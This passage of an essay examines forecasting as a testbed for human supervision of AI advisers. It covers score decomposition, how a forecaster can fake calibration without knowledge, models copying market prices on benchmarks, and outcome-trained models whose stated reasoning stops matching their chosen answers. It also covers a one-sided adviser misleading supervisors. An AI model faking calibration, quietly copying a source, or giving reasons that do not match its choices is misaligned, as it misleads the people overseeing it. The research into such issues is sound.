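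The model counts overconfidence, a calibration problem, as noise, but noise also reduces discrimination. Suppose that on a random half of the questions, B chooses between 80% and 20% by coin toss. The events B rates at 80% now happen only 65% of the time, and those B rates at 20% happen 35% of the time. Discrimination falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, calibration error rises from 0 to 0.0225, and the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, no better than A's. Correcting the forecasts to 65% and 35% would recover only a quarter of the loss.

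Much of what counts as noise reduction in the model is therefore better sorting of events, which most people would call better judgment. Weighing the same evidence the same way each time is also useful in research and policy. But a supervision method that only reduces noise would be of limited use. A follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging several answers from one AI could give the same benefit without any supervisor, and it would not correct an adviser that is consistently wrong or misleading.

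Competition can also weaken the incentive a proper score gives forecasters to report their true beliefs. About ten days before questions resolved, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, and their forecasts were too low on average. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them were trying to win. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% expects a slightly better score 19 times out of 20 and a worse one the other time. This lowers their expected score but might improve their chance of coming first. Researchers who pay supervisors or train AI advisers should base rewards on scores rather than rankings.

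### Why calibration alone is easy to fake

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a better Brier score (0 versus 0.25).

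Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing how often it rains. They describe a game between a forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can defeat it, for example by making it rain whenever the rule gives a probability below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as desired over a long enough run, whatever sequence Nature picks.

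One simple method of this kind works as follows:

1. The forecaster allows only certain probabilities, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each one, the forecaster keeps a tally of whether rain has been more or less frequent than stated.
3. Rain can't be less frequent than 0% or more frequent than 100%. So there must be two neighbouring values, say 40% and 41%, where 40% has been too low (or exactly right) and 41% has been too high (or exactly right).
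4. The forecaster picks between these two with a suitably weighted coin. Whether or not it rains, the expected changes in the two errors nearly cancel, so the errors stay small compared with the number of forecasts.

None of this requires knowledge of the weather. A supervisor who trusts an AI adviser because its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time could therefore be trusting one that has no knowledge of the subject.

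Comparing forecasters by a proper score is much harder to game than a calibration test. Anyone who states a probability other than the true one can expect a worse Brier score than an expert who states the true one, and randomising doesn't help. Over enough questions, an ignorant forecaster can match the expert's score only by giving the same probabilities.

Foster and Hart prove that anyone who can see an uncalibrated forecaster's predictions can get a better score in the long run without adding any insight of their own. They can replace each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing. Someone who watches C would soon learn to say 80% whenever C says 95%, and their score would approach 0.16, which is better than C's 0.1825.

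In a supervision experiment, a person could beat the AI alone by learning that it is overconfident and moving its forecasts towards 50%. This correction is useful, but a few lines of code could make it too. Researchers should therefore also compare supervisors' forecasts with an automatically recalibrated version of the AI's.

Which forecaster has more insight can also depend on the scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but a forecaster who discriminates better than another under one rule may not do so under a different rule. This is because different decisions need different information. Suppose forecaster D is certain, and right, about 36% of questions and says 50% about the rest. D's Brier score is $0.64 \times 0.25 = 0.16$, the same as B's. Someone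 who makes even £1 bets that events will happen would expect to win £30 per 100 questions with B's forecasts and £18 with D's. Someone who must risk £9 to win £1 would still win £18 with D's forecasts but could never expect to profit from B's. An average score may therefore not show which forecaster is more useful for a particular decision.

### Copying the market price

A prediction market is the easiest source of expertise to copy. Its prices are public and combine many people's information, so a forecaster can get a good score by repeating them.

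The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which language models and people forecast unresolved questions, some taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites and some generated from data such as economic statistics. Some models are given the market's forecast in their prompts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, had learned to copy that forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point. It submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

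In Karger, Chen and colleagues' *ForecastBench* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better on market questions when it saw the crowd's forecast (a Brier score of 0.107) than when it did not (0.133). On the other questions, which had no crowd forecast, it scored 0.138 in both conditions. The comparison used only 76 market questions. The scoring also favoured copying the crowd, because the benchmark graded forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's latest forecast.

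The best models were also getting better at forecasting without copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that these models' scores on market questions improved by about 0.036 a year when they saw no prices, compared with 0.015 a year when they did.

Murphy's breakdown can't be used to identify someone who copies the market's forecasts, because the copier has the market's discrimination as well as its calibration. The choice of comparison matters. Siegert makes a similar point about weather forecasts, using predictions of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. The forecasts showed discrimination of 0.079, on a score suited to temperatures, when compared with the long-run average. This fell to 0.043 when the baseline was a simple forecast based on the previous summer, which picked up the warming trend, so nearly half of the apparent skill was available to anyone who had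 the previous summer's temperature.

For forecasting questions, the equivalent is to measure the improvement over the market price, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) does for AI agents. If the market price is 60%, an agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, so the agent's edge is 0.12. An agent that copies the market price always has an edge of zero. The average edge over many questions splits into a difference in discrimination and a difference in calibration, which shows whether the agent had insight that the market price didn't reflect or only corrected the market's confidence.

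*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that leading models had Brier scores similar to the market's but were better calibrated. Both forecast the same events, so the outcome variance was the same, and Murphy's formula implies that the market was probably better at discrimination. This inference is only approximate because the study measured calibration differently, but it shows how forecasters with similar scores can differ in insight.

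A pseudonymous analysis of later ForecastBench data, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, suggests that few forecasters add anything to the market price. On its index, always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.93 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The market had an unfair advantage in this last comparison, because its price was ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. The two entries that came closest to beating it were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters it had roughly matched, who had also seen the market prices.

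Following a well-informed crowd is a sensible way to forecast. But most research and policy advice has no market price to copy, so an adviser that forecasts well by copying may be of no use there. Leaving the price out of the AI's instructions may not prevent copying, because more capable models could look it up, as Bastani and colleagues point out. Experimenters need to control what the AI can search for and include some questions that no market covers.

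### What models learn from forecasting practice

If forecast scores reward insight, training a model on them should teach it more than how confident to be. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* by training OpenForecaster, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions they had generated from news articles. Most of the questions were open-ended, such as who Ukraine's next prime minister would be. The model gave one answer and a probability $q$ that it was right. It scored $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

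When the researchers rewarded only right answers, the model became so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had given every answer a probability of zero. Rewarding only the Brier score led it to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions.

The arithmetic explains why. A model that honestly gives its answer a probability of $q$ expects to score

$$q\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-q)q^2 = q^2.$$

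Working out an answer that has a 10% chance of being right therefore earns an expected reward of only 0.01. A proper score rewards insight, but on hard questions it gives very little for partial insight. Adding a separate reward of 1 for each right answer raised the expected reward to 0.11 and gave the model no reason to misstate its confidence. With this combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" on only about 4% of questions.

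The final model improved in both accuracy and calibration. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, though some larger models answered more questions correctly.

A smaller training run shows roughly where the gains came from. After training on 20,000 open-ended questions, the model's accuracy on held-back questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. Murphy's algebra also works for this score:

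$$\text{score} = (\text{accuracy})^2 + \text{discrimination} - \text{calibration error}.$$

Discrimination here means the model's ability to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy squared rose from 0.037 to 0.050, so more right answers account for only about 0.013 of the 0.095 total gain. The rest came from the model assigning confidence to its answers more accurately. Accuracy improved more in Llama 3.1 8B, which started from a much lower level and gained 25 percentage points on the test questions.

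The evidence on consistency is mixed. Chandak and colleagues asked the model sets of related questions and measured how much a bettor could make from contradictions in its answers. The main text reports a 44% improvement on this measure, but the detailed results show an average improvement of 15%. After training, the model was better at judging the chance that two events would both happen, but worse at the simpler task of making the probabilities that an event would and would not happen add up to 100%. The potential profit from this second kind of error rose by 46%.

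*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives better evidence that models can learn insight from forecast scores. It compares models trained with different proper scoring rules, using Satopää and colleagues' method to split their improvements into changes in bias, information and noise. Models with similar overall improvements had improved in different ways. Training on the Brier score produced the largest estimated gain from information and little from noise reduction, while another rule produced the largest gain from reduced bias.

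Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster was also better calibrated on a test of obscure facts and two sets of difficult exam questions, none of which involved forecasting. This could help a supervisor, who could use the model's stated confidence to spend more time checking answers that are probably wrong. But calibration is the only improvement they report carrying over to these tests.

Even within forecasting, training on one kind of question did not reliably help with another. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely raised the model's score on open-ended ones, from −0.009 to 0.004. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The researchers had to train on both kinds to get good results on both.

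## How much room does chance leave above the best human forecasters?

No amount of training would let a model predict a fair coin toss. Chance plays some part in most events, and it limits how good a forecaster's score can get. If an event has a true probability of $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ comes from the forecaster's error. The rest, $q(1-q)$, is irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could have removed using the information available at the time. For an event with a 70% chance, this term is 0.21. A human expert who says 65% has an expected score of 0.2125, so even a perfect forecaster would do better by only 0.0025.

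If the best human forecasters' probabilities are already close to the true ones, no AI can forecast much better than they do, however capable it is at other things. Forecasting experiments could then show whether people can supervise an adviser about as good as an expert, but not whether they can supervise one far better than any expert, which is the case that matters most.

We can't directly measure how close people are to the limit set by chance, because we see only whether an event happens, not its probability $q$. If experts average a Brier score of 0.12, irreducible uncertainty might account for 0.11 of that, or for 0.05. The evidence is therefore indirect, starting with whether AI has outperformed the best human forecasters yet.

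### AI forecasters against the best people

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, and no large test had shown a clear overall lead for either.

AI drew level with superforecasters on ForecastBench that summer. In October, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* by the economist Tim Harford (2026) reported scores on the benchmark's index, where constant 50% forecasts score 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models with no special tuning a little above 61. Harford explains that someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to everything that then happened would also score 68.9. That person's Brier score would be $0.311^2 \approx 0.097$, while the ordinary person's 62.8 corresponds in the same way to about 0.138.

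The claim of parity dates from July, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Cassi, the leading system, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were 0.14 to 0.16. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

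Leads on this benchmark have also disappeared before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by April, as more questions resolved. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the reversal did happen. By July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which covers only the benchmark's data-based questions.

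Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison called FutureEval. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs (bots) answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
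|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest result, a lead of 0.26 points for the professionals. The p-value was 0.935, which implies the wide interval in the last row, so the data are compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

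Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In July, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems took the first two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander warns that luck plays a large part in who wins.

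### Is there a ceiling just above them?

After two years of rapid improvement, AI forecasts as well as the best people. It may go on to surpass them, or both may be reaching the same limit on accuracy.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted the second outcome in 2025, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology". They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that human limitations rarely matter much outside tasks like chess, because the main limitation is speed and most work doesn't depend on it. In forecasting, they think the remaining error is mostly chance. Only a clear AI lead would count against their prediction. They don't say how large it would have to be, because they are unsure how much to allow for known human weaknesses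 such as poor calibration. That allowance could be important, since Satopää and colleagues attributed most of superforecasters' advantage over other people to less noise and bias. A machine that was merely more consistent than a superforecaster might therefore forecast somewhat better too.

De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives a reason to think speed may matter more than that. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. A person with unlimited time could have done the same, but no competitor was going to. Bots also have technical faults, such as being unable to read some web pages, which de Neufville takes as a sign that they are still some way short of the best they could do.

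The main dispute is over how much extra information helps. The best evidence that it helps little comes from sport. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with polls and very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. One of the football models uses just three numbers. It starts from the 58% of games that home teams win and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8 of 16, the model gives the home team a $58\% + (75\% - 50\%)/2 = 70.5\%$ chance of winning.

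| Method | Root mean square error, chance of a home win | Typical error in the final points difference |
|---|---|---|
| Always 58% for the home team | 0.49 | 14.5 |
| Three-number model | 0.47 | 13.7 |
| Las Vegas betting market | 0.46 | 13.3 |

(The Brier score is the square of the error in the middle column.) The market takes account of injuries, weather and tactics, and is backed by large sums of money. It predicted the points difference 3% better than the three-number model, so two or three numbers held nearly all the information that helped.

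Reeves, one of the paper's authors, concludes from this in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that AI might become slightly better than the best people at forecasting, but not much better. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but makes an exception for forecasting because most events people care about are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. Reeves limits this claim to the next couple of years and says it may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

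Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that he is about 70% confident AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. One of his arguments is that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch games with a predictable winner. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated their test on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The gap stayed small, with an error of 13.2 points for the market and 13.5 for the simple model. Alexander was not convinced. He points out that markets' Brier scores on the sports questions were about 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while the professionals beat that baseline by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, which are mostly about geopolitics.

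This shows that a limit measured on football doesn't carry over to geopolitics, but it is much weaker evidence about how far anyone could outperform the professionals, because the 0.13 partly measures how many questions are easy. If every question concerned an event with a 1% chance, such as the US bombing Canada next month, a forecaster who said 2% would beat the 50% baseline by 0.24. One who gave the exact probability of 1% would improve on that by only 0.0001.

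Alexander also tries to guess the size of the remaining room, using three analogies:

- the gap between a simple statistical model and a prediction market;
- the gap between ordinary superforecasters and Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team;
- the gap between chess champions and computers, which can now give a champion a start of more than two pawns.

Alexander estimates that when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. Alexander says these numbers are rough and rest partly on guesswork.

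Improvements of 4 to 12 percentage points sound modest, but they are averages over cases in which the AI moves the right way and cases in which it moves the wrong way. Suppose that whenever the market says 50%, the AI knows the true chance to be either $0.5+d$ or $0.5-d$, each equally often. Among events that happen, its average forecast is

$$(0.5+d)^2 + (0.5-d)^2 = 0.5 + 2d^2.$$

An average of 54% therefore means $d \approx 0.14$, so the AI would forecast 64% or 36% on questions where the market is at 50%. An average of 62% means forecasts of roughly 75% or 25%. The Brier score would improve by $d^2$, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. An adviser that correctly disagreed with the best available forecast by 14 to 25 points would be hard to supervise.

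#### When a plateau is only a lack of information

An AI whose scores stop improving may not have reached the limit set by chance. One developer trained language models on resolved questions, at first giving them a fixed summary of the evidence on each question. The models improved, then levelled off at a point that depended on the length of the summaries. The developer then let the models search archived web pages and news from before each question resolved. With search, a mid-sized open model kept improving on 100 questions from the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament and had not levelled off. It still fell short of the best forecasting systems, and 100 questions is a small sample.

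The fixed summaries had themselves limited how low the error could go. Irreducible uncertainty depends on what the forecaster can find out, so it is lower for an AI that can read everything public in every language than for a person with one afternoon for research. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, by FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, reports a smaller gain from more research. A model improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 by splitting each question into three to five smaller ones and researching those before making its forecast, so, as in football, a lot of extra work produced a small improvement.

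This dispute affects how well forecasting can test supervision. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the same holds for most judgment, advisers far better than the best people will be rare in every field, and the problem the test was designed for will mostly go away. If Alexander is right, the test will soon have advisers that forecast much better than any human supervisor. If Reeves is right, AI will be far ahead of people in research and programming but only slightly ahead in forecasting, so researchers will be practising supervision in one of the few fields where the gap stays small.

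### How many questions it takes to see a difference

In July, Alexander expected to have a good idea of who was right within a year and a decisive answer within two. That timeline depends on having enough questions, because chance limits the differences between forecasters and also makes them harder to detect. A short calculation shows how much harder.

In a hypothetical example, one forecaster's estimates of the true probability $q$ have a root-mean-square error of 0.10, another's have an error of 0.05, and the two forecasters' errors are independent. The average of $q(1-q)$ over the questions is 0.2, as it would be if every event had a chance of about 72% or 28%.

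1. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two forecasters' errors on a question and $o$ for the outcome. The difference between their Brier scores on that question is
$$(e_1^2 - e_2^2) + 2(e_1 - e_2)(q - o).$$
2. The part with $o$ in it is luck. It averages out to zero in the long run, so the expected gap is $0.10^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.0075$.
3. On any one question, luck swamps that gap. Its variance is $4 \times (0.10^2 + 0.05^2) \times 0.2 = 0.01$, so its standard deviation is 0.1, about 13 times the gap. (The variation in $e_1^2 - e_2^2$ is small enough to ignore.)
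4. Over $n$ questions, the standard error of the average difference is $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors.
5. This gives
$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.1}{0.0075}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400.$$

One of these forecasters is half as far from the truth as the other, but it still takes 1,400 questions to show the difference reliably. In a fifty-question contest, about the length of a Metaculus Cup, the worse forecaster would finish ahead 30% of the time. The same method gives very different numbers for other pairs of forecasters.

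| Typical errors of the two forecasters | Expected Brier gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.0375 | 190 |
| 0.10 and 0 (perfect) | 0.0100 | 630 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.0075 | 1,400 |
| 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.0019 | 31,000 |

Real tournaments are about this noisy. The spring FutureEval comparison used 99 questions, and its confidence interval implies that the score difference on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the professionals' true lead were the observed 1.25 points, confirming it would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments of that size. The bots' score changed by about one point from spring to summer, with a p-value of 0.784, so the change doesn't show whether progress has stopped.

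The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If questions come in groups of five about the same election or war, and luck has a correlation of 0.2 between questions in the same group, researchers need $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as many questions, or about 2,500.

Supervision experiments need fewer questions because they compare an AI's forecast with the same forecast after a person has questioned it. The two will usually be close, so much of the luck cancels out. If supervision reduces the typical error from 0.10 to 0.09, and the errors before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the number of questions needed falls from 31,000 to about 3,300. That is still far more than any such experiment has used. Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 participants but only six questions, and Ming had 30 questions. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this,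 because all their forecasts are scored against the same few outcomes.

Writing thousands of questions used to be impractical, but AI has made it fairly cheap. FutureSearch also says that separating good forecasters from great ones takes 1,000 or more questions. It had AI agents write 14,073 candidates from news articles and company reports, and other agents filter them down to 1,499. On these, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149. When the company resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time.

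Agents also resolved the questions, and they made four errors in a sample of 100 that an expert checked by hand. A forecaster who rightly gives an event 99% scores 0.98 instead of 0.0001 if the question is resolved incorrectly. At a 4% error rate, that adds about 0.04 to the average score, five times the gap in the worked example. These errors affect all confident forecasters about equally, so they matter less for comparisons than for absolute scores. But they penalise justified certainty, and a superhuman forecaster would more often be justifiably certain.

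Researchers can avoid most of the luck in scoring forecasts if they can replay the same events many times. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like to see the distribution of outcomes. They could then score a forecast against the share of replays in which the event happened. With 100 replays per question and normally distributed errors, they could tell the two forecasters in the worked example apart with about 45 questions instead of 1,400. This test could also measure how far the best human forecasters are from the true probabilities, but only in the game, and the argument about the ceiling concerns how predictable the real world is.

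### Ways to make room for the test

Even if chance leaves little room above the best forecasters, researchers can widen the gap between adviser and supervisor by choosing weaker supervisors, as in sandwiching. On ForecastBench, the gap between ordinary people and the best AI systems corresponds to about 0.04 on the Brier score, in the middle of the range that Alexander's analogies suggest for a superhuman forecaster's lead over the best people. A few hundred questions would be enough to study a gap that size.

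This setup can't reproduce a situation in which nobody knows better than the adviser. When an ordinary person questions an expert-level forecaster, some people already understand the forecaster's arguments and have learned to criticise them. The researchers can use that knowledge when they design the method, for instance by teaching supervisors which mistakes to look for. Expecting the method to still work on arguments that no person has mastered requires the same extrapolation that Cotra thought was probably safe and that Engels and colleagues gave some reason to doubt.

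Expert and AI forecasts are also becoming harder to separate. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters use language models too, so the human level that AI has to beat is rising. Experiments that compare AI with unaided experts may soon no longer reflect how any experts work.

Chance also limits how much helpful advice can improve a forecast much more than it limits how much harmful advice can worsen one. In the earlier example of the persuasive adviser, the supervisor's error was 0.30 after one-sided advice and 0.05 after honest advice, and fewer than 100 questions would be enough to detect a difference that large. So even if Reeves is right, forecasts can show whether a method of supervision protects people from being misled by a capable adviser, but they would be less useful for showing that people can recognise and accept advice that is right for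 reasons they can't understand.

#### Questions that depend on knowledge

Researchers could instead pick questions on which luck plays a small part. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, which someone who really understood both AI and economics might answer with near certainty. But researchers might have to wait until 2050 to check the answer. Questions about outcomes that are already decided but not yet announced would be better, such as the result of a drug trial whose last patient has finished treatment, or a census count still being processed. Someone who knew enough could answer these with almost no uncertainty.

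Researchers have to choose such questions without looking at the outcomes, because choosing the ones that an AI got right would select for its luck. They could have a model forecast each candidate question twice, once with a little background information and once with much more. If the extra information changes the forecast substantially, knowledge probably matters on that question, though irrelevant material can also sway a model.

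But questions that reward knowledge often reward looking things up. AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-based questions in May 2026, before it matched them overall, and the institute suggests that language models are especially well suited to collecting data and working out base rates. The spring FutureEval results show a similar pattern. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions and lost by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, though these samples are tiny.

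Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that even some of ForecastBench's market questions, which are supposed to need more judgment, can be answered largely from past data. Its examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A supervisor can check a forecast like this against temperature records. Questions about a new political crisis, where there is little data, are closer to those on which people will want AI's advice, but luck is also likely to affect their outcomes most. Researchers who choose questions to reduce the role of luck may therefore also remove much of the need for judgment.

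#### Stronger baselines

Another reply is to accept that the room is small and measure it by comparing forecasters with a strong baseline rather than with perfection. In football, the Las Vegas market's Brier score is about 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%, but only about 0.01 better than the three-number model's. Anyone who could do a simple sum could therefore have matched most of the market's apparent skill. For forecasting questions with no market price, a simple statistical model could serve as the baseline.

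A strong baseline makes it clearer what a forecaster has added, but the addition is smaller and takes more questions to detect. Goel and colleagues could measure the market's slim advantage because they had 31 years of football results. AI forecasters have no such record. None of the ForecastBench entries that Dominus analysed clearly beat the market price. That could mean market prices are close to the limit set by chance, or that entries slightly better than the market have not yet answered enough questions for their advantage to show.

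## What does a probability leave out that a supervisor of longer work must judge?

Suppose a town asks an AI how likely its river is to flood the town centre in the next six years, and the AI answers 62%. The town also asks what to do about the risk, and the AI replies with a 40-page plan that recommends a flood barrier.

A supervisor who accepts the forecast can go wrong in only two ways, because the number is either too high or too low. If the true chance is 55%, accepting 62% worsens the expected Brier score by $0.07^2 = 0.0049$. The plan can go wrong in ways that have no common scale:

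- It may leave out the best option, such as moving the electricity substation and the clinic to higher ground.
- It may frame the choice misleadingly, by comparing the barrier only with doing nothing.
- It may contain an error on page 30. If the river has a 15% chance of flooding the centre each year, the plan might add this up six times to get 90%, when the chance of at least one flood is $1 - 0.85^6 \approx 62\%$.
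- It may answer the wrong question, if most of the town's flood damage comes from blocked drains.

A careful reader could find the error on page 30 by checking every page, but would not find an option that none of the pages mention.

### One bit per outcome

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. For an event with probability $p$, the average information in the outcome is

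$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The outcome of a yes-or-no question gives, on average, at most 1 bit of information when the probability is 50%, 0.96 bits at 62% and 0.29 bits at 95%. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the argument behind the forecast. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes this point about training AI on pass-or-fail tasks, where a model may write a million tokens and receive a single bit of feedback. Identifying which of 40 pages contains the only error takes $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, and saying whether each page is sound could take 40. *STRIDE* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. Many different faulty arguments get the same pass-or-fail mark, so the mark can't show where or why a mistake occurred.

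Chance further limits what an outcome can reveal about the reasoning behind a forecast. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being flawed. If all ten are sound, the predicted event happens 80% of the time, and if any is flawed, it happens 50% of the time. When the event doesn't happen, the probability that a given step was flawed rises from 5% to only about 8%, and the increase is the same for all ten steps. When the event happens, that probability falls to about 4%.

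Many outcomes together can teach more than this suggests. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that learned to find faulty steps in mathematical reasoning from about 3,200 solutions, each labelled only by whether its final answer was right. The model wrote out an analysis of each solution before judging it, and scored 77.7 out of 100 on a test of locating such errors, far above earlier checkers trained on final answers. But in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas even if a forecaster reasons perfectly, events given a 62% chance will fail to happen 38% of the time.

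### Right for the wrong reasons

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory, or inaccurate with a good one. The error on page 30 shows how easily this happens. If the river floods the centre, the faulty forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, and the correct forecast of 62% gets a worse 0.14. Since the true probability of a flood is 62%, the faulty forecast scores better 62% of the time.

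Averaging over many questions fixes this, since the expected scores are 0.31 for the faulty forecast and 0.24 for the correct one. It doesn't help when mistakes cancel out. Suppose the AI overestimates the coming rain and wrongly assumes that the council has dredged the river. The mistakes push the forecast in opposite directions, and it comes out at 62%. As long as they keep cancelling, resolving more questions won't expose them. But they would matter if the town used the same reasoning to decide whether to dredge.

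Training on outcomes can also make a model's stated reasons worse while its answers improve. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to analyse a chess position in writing and then choose a move. Chess suits this experiment because a chess program can check each claim in the analysis. The table shows the results for one model with 8 billion parameters.

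| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated winning chances | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the analysis only | 21% | 31 points | 96% |
| Plus reward for the right move | 53% | 45 points | 72% |
| Plus reward for the right move and correct claims | 54% | 22 points | 98% |

The same pattern appeared in grade-school mathematics. Rewarding correct claims solved the problem without reducing accuracy, but it requires a way to check each claim, and there is no equivalent of the chess program for checking most claims in a forecaster's reasoning.

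### What forecasters state and what their activations show

A supervisor might hope to make up for how little the outcome reveals by reading the AI's reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested how well that reasoning reflects what drives a forecast in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026). They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to answer open-ended questions about the news. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right.

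The probe's estimates were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so recalibrating the stated numbers might have worked as well. On two general-purpose models, the probe did distinguish them better than stated confidence did, though for one model the advantage was not significant after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning already revealed the answer.

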